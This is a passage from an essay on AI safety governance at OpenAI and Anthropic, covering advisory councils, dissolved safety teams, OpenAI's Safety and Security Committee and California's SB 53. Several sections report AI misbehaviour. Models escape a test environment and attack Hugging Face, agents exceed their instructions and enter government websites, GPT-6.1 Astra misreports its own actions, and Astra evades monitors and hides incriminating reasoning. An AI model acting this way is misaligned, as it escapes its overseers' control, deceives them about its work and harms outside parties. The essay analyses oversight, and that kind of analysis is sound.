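Critics noticed a gap, which an Ars Technica article put in its headline: *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI said the council's members would advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The company promised regular meetings but added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not give the council the right to delay a product or publish its advice.

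OpenAI had already consulted some of the council's members individually about its new parental controls. They helped it choose which controls to build first and made its messages to parents of distressed teenagers more caring. OpenAI later worked with the council on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. As with DeepMind's health panel, the advisers improved features that the company already wanted.

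The members were not hostile to chatbots. De Choudhury, for example, told Ars Technica that a bond with a machine could be better than none for people without human connection. OpenAI therefore could not easily dismiss the members as opponents of its business when all eight later objected to the same product.

### Altman's announcement

A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He had not warned employees, and the timing annoyed some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The council had first met the week before. It isn't clear whether anyone mentioned the plan at that meeting, but if Altman's staff learned of it from X, the advisers may have too.

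After a wave of criticism, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described this defence as defiant in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. Altman had a reasonable point, since adults may buy erotic novels without asking a psychologist, and a company that forbids them to write one with ChatGPT is making a moral choice on their behalf. But the council's objections mostly concerned how ChatGPT differs from a novel, in that it replies to its users and can remember what they said the day before.

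### The council's objections

In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, which it called adult mode. All eight members opposed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and minors would find ways to reach it. One member mentioned people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

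Employees similarly feared compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and users neglecting real relationships. OpenAI said it was training its models to discourage exclusive dependence and to encourage users to keep up their friendships, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. It also limited the planned launch to text, with no erotic images, voice or video.

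The council's prediction about minors was easier to check. OpenAI uses software that estimates a user's age from their account and behaviour. At one stage it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT every week, so at that rate the software would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

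The Financial Times reported a lower figure of about 10%, which The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) interprets as one user in ten. The two figures may measure different things. An error rate for all users includes adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers, which only inconveniences them. The figure that matters for child safety is the share of minors who pass as adults. OpenAI could reduce that share by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but more adults would then have to prove their age.

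### Why the launch never came

OpenAI missed its December launch date for adult mode, then postponed the launch again in early March 2026. The Financial Times reported on 25 March that the company had put the feature on hold indefinitely.

| When | What OpenAI did | Reported reasons | The council's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moved the launch to early 2026 | Urgent work on the main product; age prediction not yet available worldwide | Probably none, since its reported objection came in January |
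| Early March 2026 | Postponed again, with no new date | Higher-priority products, internal concerns, technical problems | Possibly one of the internal concerns |
| Late March 2026 | Put the project on hold | Investors' doubts, staff objections, unsafe output, legal risk | Some, since OpenAI now wanted research on emotional attachment |

In December, Altman had declared a "code red" and told teams to concentrate on improving ChatGPT itself, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. OpenAI introduced age prediction worldwide only in January, and eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* reported in March that its accuracy problems remained unresolved. These two facts explain the first delay without assuming that the council had any influence on it.

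Engineers also had trouble building adult mode. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI would have had to solve this problem even if every adviser had approved of the product.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation on ChatGPT's adult mode, a product with "relatively small upside". Heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes the investors' criticism and resistance within the company as reportedly decisive. By then OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. An erotic chatbot that teenagers could reach would have been very hard to defend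 in court.

Staff who objected had no more formal power than the council. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president for product policy, told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. Futurism, citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI fired her in January after a male employee accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the firing may have made other employees more careful about objecting.

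The best evidence of the council's influence is OpenAI's own explanation that it wanted long-term research on "sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding. Emotional attachment was the council's main concern, but employees had raised it too. The council's views became public only because somebody told the Journal about them, and OpenAI shelved the project later the same month. The leak may have influenced the decision more than the January meeting did, since investors and lawyers could now read that OpenAI's chosen experts had warned it about suicide.

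The council therefore probably helped to stop adult mode, but not alone. In January OpenAI had heard the unanimous objection and still intended to launch. If the age checks had worked and investors had liked the idea, nothing in the council's terms would have prevented the launch.

For several weeks, OpenAI also used the council as cover. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An update on our mental health-related work* that it was working closely with the council's experts. It did not mention that all of them had opposed a product it still planned to release. A parent who read the post could reasonably have assumed the experts approved of OpenAI's plans.

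Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that adult mode still had no launch date in early September 2026 and that ChatGPT's usual limits on erotic content applied. OpenAI has meanwhile found a safer use for age prediction. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a stricter version for every user OpenAI identifies as under 18, without romantic language or any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings. If the software misses a teenager, they get the ordinary ChatGPT, which is a much less serious error than giving them adult mode.

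By June 2026 OpenAI's website listed only six council members, and Johansen and Przybylski were not among them. It is not publicly known why they were absent or whether their absence was related to adult mode.

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI's employees could examine its models much more closely than the council could. In July 2023 the company created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

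Safety researchers need computing power because they test their methods by training and running large models. The same chips train new products and serve paying customers, so a guaranteed share protects research from managers who need the chips for those uses.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, after several other safety researchers had left, and Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI was gradually depleting its safety staff. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to become a "safety-first" company, according to Malay Mail (2024). Altman agreed that "we have a lot more to do".

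OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members to other research groups. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. The promise had no yearly schedule, so the company could argue that most of the computing power was still to come. But the team lasted less than one of the promised four years, so it no longer existed to use the rest.

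John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment research, left for Anthropic three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later disclosed the Bing test in India, also left in 2024 and told Fortune (2024) that people focused on long-term safety were being "increasingly marginalized". Other prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, have been sceptical of the dangers these teams studied. A manager who shares their view could see the change as a sensible use of talented people. If the Fortune report is right, OpenAI also failed to deliver the computing power it had promised, which is harder to defend.

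### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Quartz reported that Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI.

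OpenAI reassigned the team's economists to its new chief economist and distributed the other members among different teams, according to Fortune (2024). The economists had an obvious place to go because OpenAI still wanted their research, but the policy researchers did not. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left about a month later and wrote that she could not see a place to continue that kind of work inside the company.

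A month before Brundage left, OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August. Because the team promoted the mission and did not test models, its closure probably made little direct difference to what OpenAI released. But employees who thought a product conflicted with the mission, as some did with adult mode, had one fewer group to support them.

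### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team had the more practical job of assessing whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designing ways to contain the danger. OpenAI's rules for testing such risks are called the Preparedness Framework. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team in July 2024 and stepped down less than a year later to become an intern at the company and write code again.

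In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, described the reorganisation as streamlining.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

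The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, including biology and cybersecurity, and that the work continues. Apparently nobody lost a job. The accounts disagree on whether several specialists who report to the same executive still form a team.

The name matters less than who combines the specialists' findings. For example, the biology specialist might find that a model gives only moderate help with a dangerous experiment, while the cybersecurity specialist finds that it can break into some laboratory computers. Each may consider the model acceptable, but someone who reads both reports might notice that it could steal the missing instructions. Jain can combine the findings if she has the time and enough staff, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone below her does this full time.

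### The head of ethics leaves

Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, became OpenAI's head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026. OpenAI did not announce her departure, which the Financial Times reported that August in *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. She worked on ethical approaches to building models, people's relationships with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. According to a person familiar with her role, she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and has not been replaced. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left around the same time.

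OpenAI said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams consider it while building models. Bakalar had made a similar argument, telling a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI developer should rely on a single person as its "moral centre".

Her argument for having more people think about ethics is compatible with having one person do it full time. A researcher with a deadline can easily assume that a colleague has considered an awkward question. A dedicated ethicist is no guarantee either. Meta's chief ethicist reportedly approved the rules that let chatbots flirt with children, though the public could at least ask what the ethicist had done.

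### What spreading the work changes

OpenAI's main argument for spreading out safety work is that it is more effective close to model development, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports. Google and Meta gave the same reason when they moved their teams. A central team can also become isolated, and product managers can come to treat its reports as someone else's responsibility.

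One OpenAI study illustrates both sides of this argument. In early 2025 the company and researchers at MIT studied people who used ChatGPT heavily. Based on the results, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage users in very long sessions to take a break, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI added the reminder only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. A safety researcher inside the product team might have got it added sooner, but a researcher whose manager was responsible for increasing ChatGPT's use might never have started the study.

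Work that doesn't support a product is the most vulnerable. A product group has a reason to keep someone who stops its agent from deleting customers' files, but much less reason to pay for research on machine consciousness or on how governments should prepare for AGI. Superalignment's staff also lost a leader who could argue to senior executives for computing power. After a reorganisation, each researcher has to ask for it from a manager who has other uses for the same chips.

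When safety work is spread across many teams, outsiders lose a way to check on the company. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, reporters could compare what happened to the team with what it had been promised. If a company quietly cuts safety work by a third across twenty teams, no team disappears and reporters may not notice. OpenAI could make up for this by publishing how many people and how much computing power it devotes to safety each year.

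On 28 September 2026, soon after the new arrangement began, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Jain said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

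The cancellation is good evidence that safety staff could still affect a major launch two months after the reorganisation, even though the model completed long tasks better than earlier ones. But a model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, described its faults as mostly mistakes and saw no sign of a new tendency to "go rogue". Customers would have complained about those faults within days. Specialists would find it harder to stop a model that customers love but that could also help a few people make a weapon.

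## OpenAI: the committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can forbid the release of a model, while the company's safety staff can only recommend against it. The committee consists of directors who are not OpenAI employees, and OpenAI has promised two US states that it will preserve these directors' powers. The chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Over the next five months, OpenAI paused training twice, released a model that it rated at its highest level of cybersecurity risk, and cancelled another. There is no public evidence that the committee made any of those decisions.

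### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, the same month the company dissolved its Superalignment team. The board gave it 90 days to review the company's safety practices and recommend improvements to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of preparedness and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company, and the committee could only advise.

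In September the committee recommended that it become independent, and the board agreed. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee, and D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, would serve with him. The new list of members did not include Altman or any other employee.

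Managers would now brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model. It had already reviewed the tests of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the full board, which included Altman, did not.

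### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated.

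OpenAI first proposed that the nonprofit stop overseeing the business. It dropped that plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, and it gave them written commitments before they agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) details the commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar ones about the committee.

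The committee belongs to the nonprofit. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including how it develops and deploys models. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it would not have to rely on a lawsuit if the company broke the contract.

The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Suppose a new model stays below OpenAI's limit for help with biological weapons but often gives its testers deceptive answers. Management could release it because it has crossed no threshold, but the committee could still stop the release. This power matters because a company writes its own thresholds and might otherwise cite them to ignore an objection.

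The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety. But if managers keep a problem from the company's board, the chair has no automatic right to hear about it.

In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits, as they would in other decisions, so a director can't oppose a delay on the grounds that it would cost the company money. But a director could still argue that an early release serves the mission, for example because hospitals and banks need a powerful model to find flaws in their software before criminals do.

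The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The change does not need the attorney general's approval, but the notice gives the office time to object or sue. The nonprofit must also hand over the contract and any important amendments. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes.

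These terms come closer than anything at Google or Microsoft to the federal rule that stops university officials from approving a study their review board has rejected. The federal rule is public, but Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. Not For Private Gain is a campaign that opposed the restructuring, and staff at two advocacy groups wrote its report.

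The campaign also points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, and asks whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The same question applies to adult mode, since the advisers who opposed it worried mainly about emotional dependence, which may or may not count as a safety issue under the contract.

### The ordinary route to a release

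Most models never need a formal refusal from the committee, because employees and managers consider the risks first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, sets out the process:

1. Staff test a new model for three kinds of danger: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior safety staff, judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level. A High model could make known kinds of severe harm easier, while a Critical one could create new ways to cause them.
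3. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to stop developing it further until they are ready.
4. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision.

The committee oversees this process and can ask managers for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This arrangement is practical because directors who meet a few times a year cannot read every test result. But it also means that when OpenAI delays a model, the obvious explanation is that managers followed their own process. Crediting the committee would require evidence that it asked for something managers had not already decided to do.

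### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model. Not For Private Gain quotes the trial transcript and adds that, according to Kolter, nobody had pushed back.

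Kolter testified under oath, so his account is stronger evidence than the press statements that make up most of the evidence about Google's and Microsoft's refusals. But he had an interest in showing that the committee worked, because the trial concerned whether OpenAI had stayed true to its charitable purpose. His account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. It's also unclear whether the requests came before or after the agreements with the two states.

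Managers did not push back, perhaps because they respected the committee or because they already expected to miss the launch date. Product teams usually want to launch on time, so the two formal requests probably did constrain OpenAI, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

The informal delays may have mattered more. Like the two review boards that caught GAO's fake device, a committee can ask for missing data, which delays a model without rejecting it. Managers who expect such questions may also run the tests earlier.

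### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter's testimony, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers under the committee's oversight, and that it was regularly briefing the committee on its emergency security measures. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson repeated that the committee was overseeing the review.

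The committee therefore had a part in the response, but it isn't publicly known whether it received any of the earlier warnings. One OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant that behaviour was, and that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

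*Not For Private Gain* reports a second missed chance. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. Testing resumed on 7 July, after repairs to a server that the models had crashed, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have come before a committee that mostly reviews launches. The agreements also cover development, so the committee could have demanded stricter controls on testing, but only if someone had told it about the problem. The chair's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped if the directors had not been told either. OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had the same difficulty in 2022, when it learned of a test in India after the test had begun.

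OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The rules would be better if they also included the committee, for instance by requiring staff to notify Kolter within a day of any escape from a test environment.

### The August pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

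Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The company also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

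Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and that its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause at the Critical level. The framework seems to have influenced a costly decision. The managers who followed it deserve credit, since a company under pressure from competitors could have looked for an excuse to carry on.

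OpenAI did not mention the committee in either announcement. In July it had been briefing the committee on security controls and their effects, so Kolter and his colleagues probably knew about the pause and may have urged it. But on the public evidence, the decision to pause was management's.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

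OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the case for releasing Astra. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

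There was also a case for waiting. Safety staff often watch for bad behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that the conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. That is reassuring only if the tests can detect most of the rule-breaking, which is harder to establish as monitoring becomes less reliable.

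Not For Private Gain objects to how OpenAI approved Astra's safeguards. The Preparedness Framework contained no standards for the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before they were added. OpenAI then designed the safeguards and decided they were sufficient within about four weeks, while preparing to launch the product. The safeguards may well be good, but nobody had set a standard in advance for judging them.

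An independent check would have been especially valuable for this decision. Under the 2024 rules, managers should have briefed the committee on Astra's tests, and under the 2025 agreements the committee could have blocked the release. It may have approved the model after careful review, or insisted on some of the safeguards. OpenAI didn't mention the committee in either of its September posts about Astra, so the public doesn't know what the committee was told or what it concluded.

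### The second pause and the cancelled model

OpenAI paused training again less than a month after restarting the large run. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reported the decision on 27 September. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

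The second pause doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon in August or that its new safeguards had failed. At least one of the incidents dated from June, when an agent got into an Australian government health portal.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was dishonest and tended to exceed its instructions. Neither *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) nor the Associated Press mentions the committee.

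The case resembles those that the "otherwise permit release" clause covers. The Preparedness Framework's three categories do not include dishonesty, so a model could mislead users without crossing any threshold. The committee could still have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but as far as outsiders know, it did not have to because management acted first.

The committee might still deserve some indirect credit. Managers who know that Kolter can refuse a model have a reason to withdraw a weak one before he sees it, and they may have learned from the two earlier delays that he would. But there are other explanations. Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI had a developer conference the next day, where a model that lied about its work would have been awkward to present. Without minutes or testimony, outsiders cannot tell how much the committee's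 power contributed.

### Part-time directors on two boards

Critics doubt that the committee can use its powers well even when it wants to. Not For Private Gain argues that the committee's members are part-time directors with no publicly known staff. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. His description leaves out the committee, which is part of the nonprofit.

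The committee's members serve part-time, as directors normally do. They can question the company's experts, but those experts report to managers who want to ship products. A few analysts who worked only for the committee could read the raw test results and notice what a summary omits. The nonprofit could get such analysts fairly easily, because the California agreement requires the company to provide reasonable staff and technology for free. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

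That board may be reluctant to press the company, because nine of the ten nonprofit directors also sat on the company's board in early September 2026. Kolter was the only exception. By the campaign's count, six of the ten had business ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, who has served on the committee since 2024, heads Quora, a major OpenAI customer. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

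Shared directors also have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing. The danger is that the nonprofit is unlikely to use its power to remove the company's directors when its own directors would have to remove themselves.

OpenAI answered part of this criticism in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did foundational work on training models with human feedback, and later founded a research organisation that studies how to align AI with human interests. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment therefore appears to satisfy the agreements' requirement that, by late October, a second director serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

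Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for a company that wants quick approvals. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the board was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

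Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second expert in AI and another member who does not share the company's board duties, but it does not add any staff. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he must now stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

### Who can tell the committee

A committee without staff depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told the committee and the Safety Advisory Group that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety groups.

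The three denied leaking information to the press and said their outside contacts had been part of their jobs. Wang also said she had opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals from one side's letter. But even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss all three, the fear they describe would be a problem for the committee, because employees who are unsure of the rules may say nothing. The committee could ask managers for clear written rules on what staff may discuss, and with whom.

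The three also asked OpenAI to keep a promise to give independent evaluators lasting access to the company, and it began to do so the following month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. Their work could give the committee the independent technical advice it lacks, provided their findings reach Kolter without first passing through the managers whose decisions they concern.

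### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

California can also act against OpenAI through SB 53, a state law that requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. It took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. The attorney general can sue a developer that does not follow its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

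The law does not set a safety standard. It turns a company's promise into a legal duty and lets the company decide what to promise, so a cautious lawyer may advise promising less. Not For Private Gain thinks OpenAI did exactly this. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The campaign considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework and lists these differences:

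| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on tests | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges risk levels and safeguards | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

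If this reading is right, California could not have used SB 53 to enforce the promise OpenAI kept when it paused in August. The research prototype behind the Hugging Face incident would also be largely outside the enforceable framework, because OpenAI used it only internally. OpenAI might reply that a legal document has to be narrower than an internal policy, which staff can interpret sensibly and revise as they learn.

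The $1 million fine is also small, roughly a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. A lawsuit could hurt more, since it might force the company to hand over internal documents while it is trying to go public. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company disputed this.

The 2025 agreement protects the committee better than SB 53, California's other tool. SB 53 does not require a company to have an independent committee, and OpenAI could rewrite its framework without asking one. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have to warn the attorney general before weakening the committee. A share sale could test that protection, because new investors may object to a committee that can stop a product without considering their profits. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contract would survive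 the sale.

### The annual report

Under the same agreement, the company must publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. It completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026.

The agreement does not require the company to discuss the committee in the report, and OpenAI could fill the report with accounts of grants and medical research. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has delayed models or required safeguards, what staff and money the committee has, and how managers informed it of the incidents before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing trade secrets. For GPT-6 Astra, the company could disclose the date the committee saw the test results, any conditions the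 committee set, and whether its members voted to approve the release.

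## Anthropic: a trust that appoints directors

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a particular model. Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave its outside overseers a less direct power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five members, can appoint and remove most of the company's directors. The trust does not approve models; the chief executive and another senior insider have made that decision.

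### Who the trustees are

Like OpenAI's for-profit company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets directors of such a company consider the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The founders created the trust to supply that accountability.

The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. According to Anthropic, they serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. This is close to the system Schuett and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*).

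Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, names four trustees as of October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist

The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid annoying its managers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that he was lenient. Anthropic could remove doubts about trustees' motives by making former trustees wait a few years before joining.

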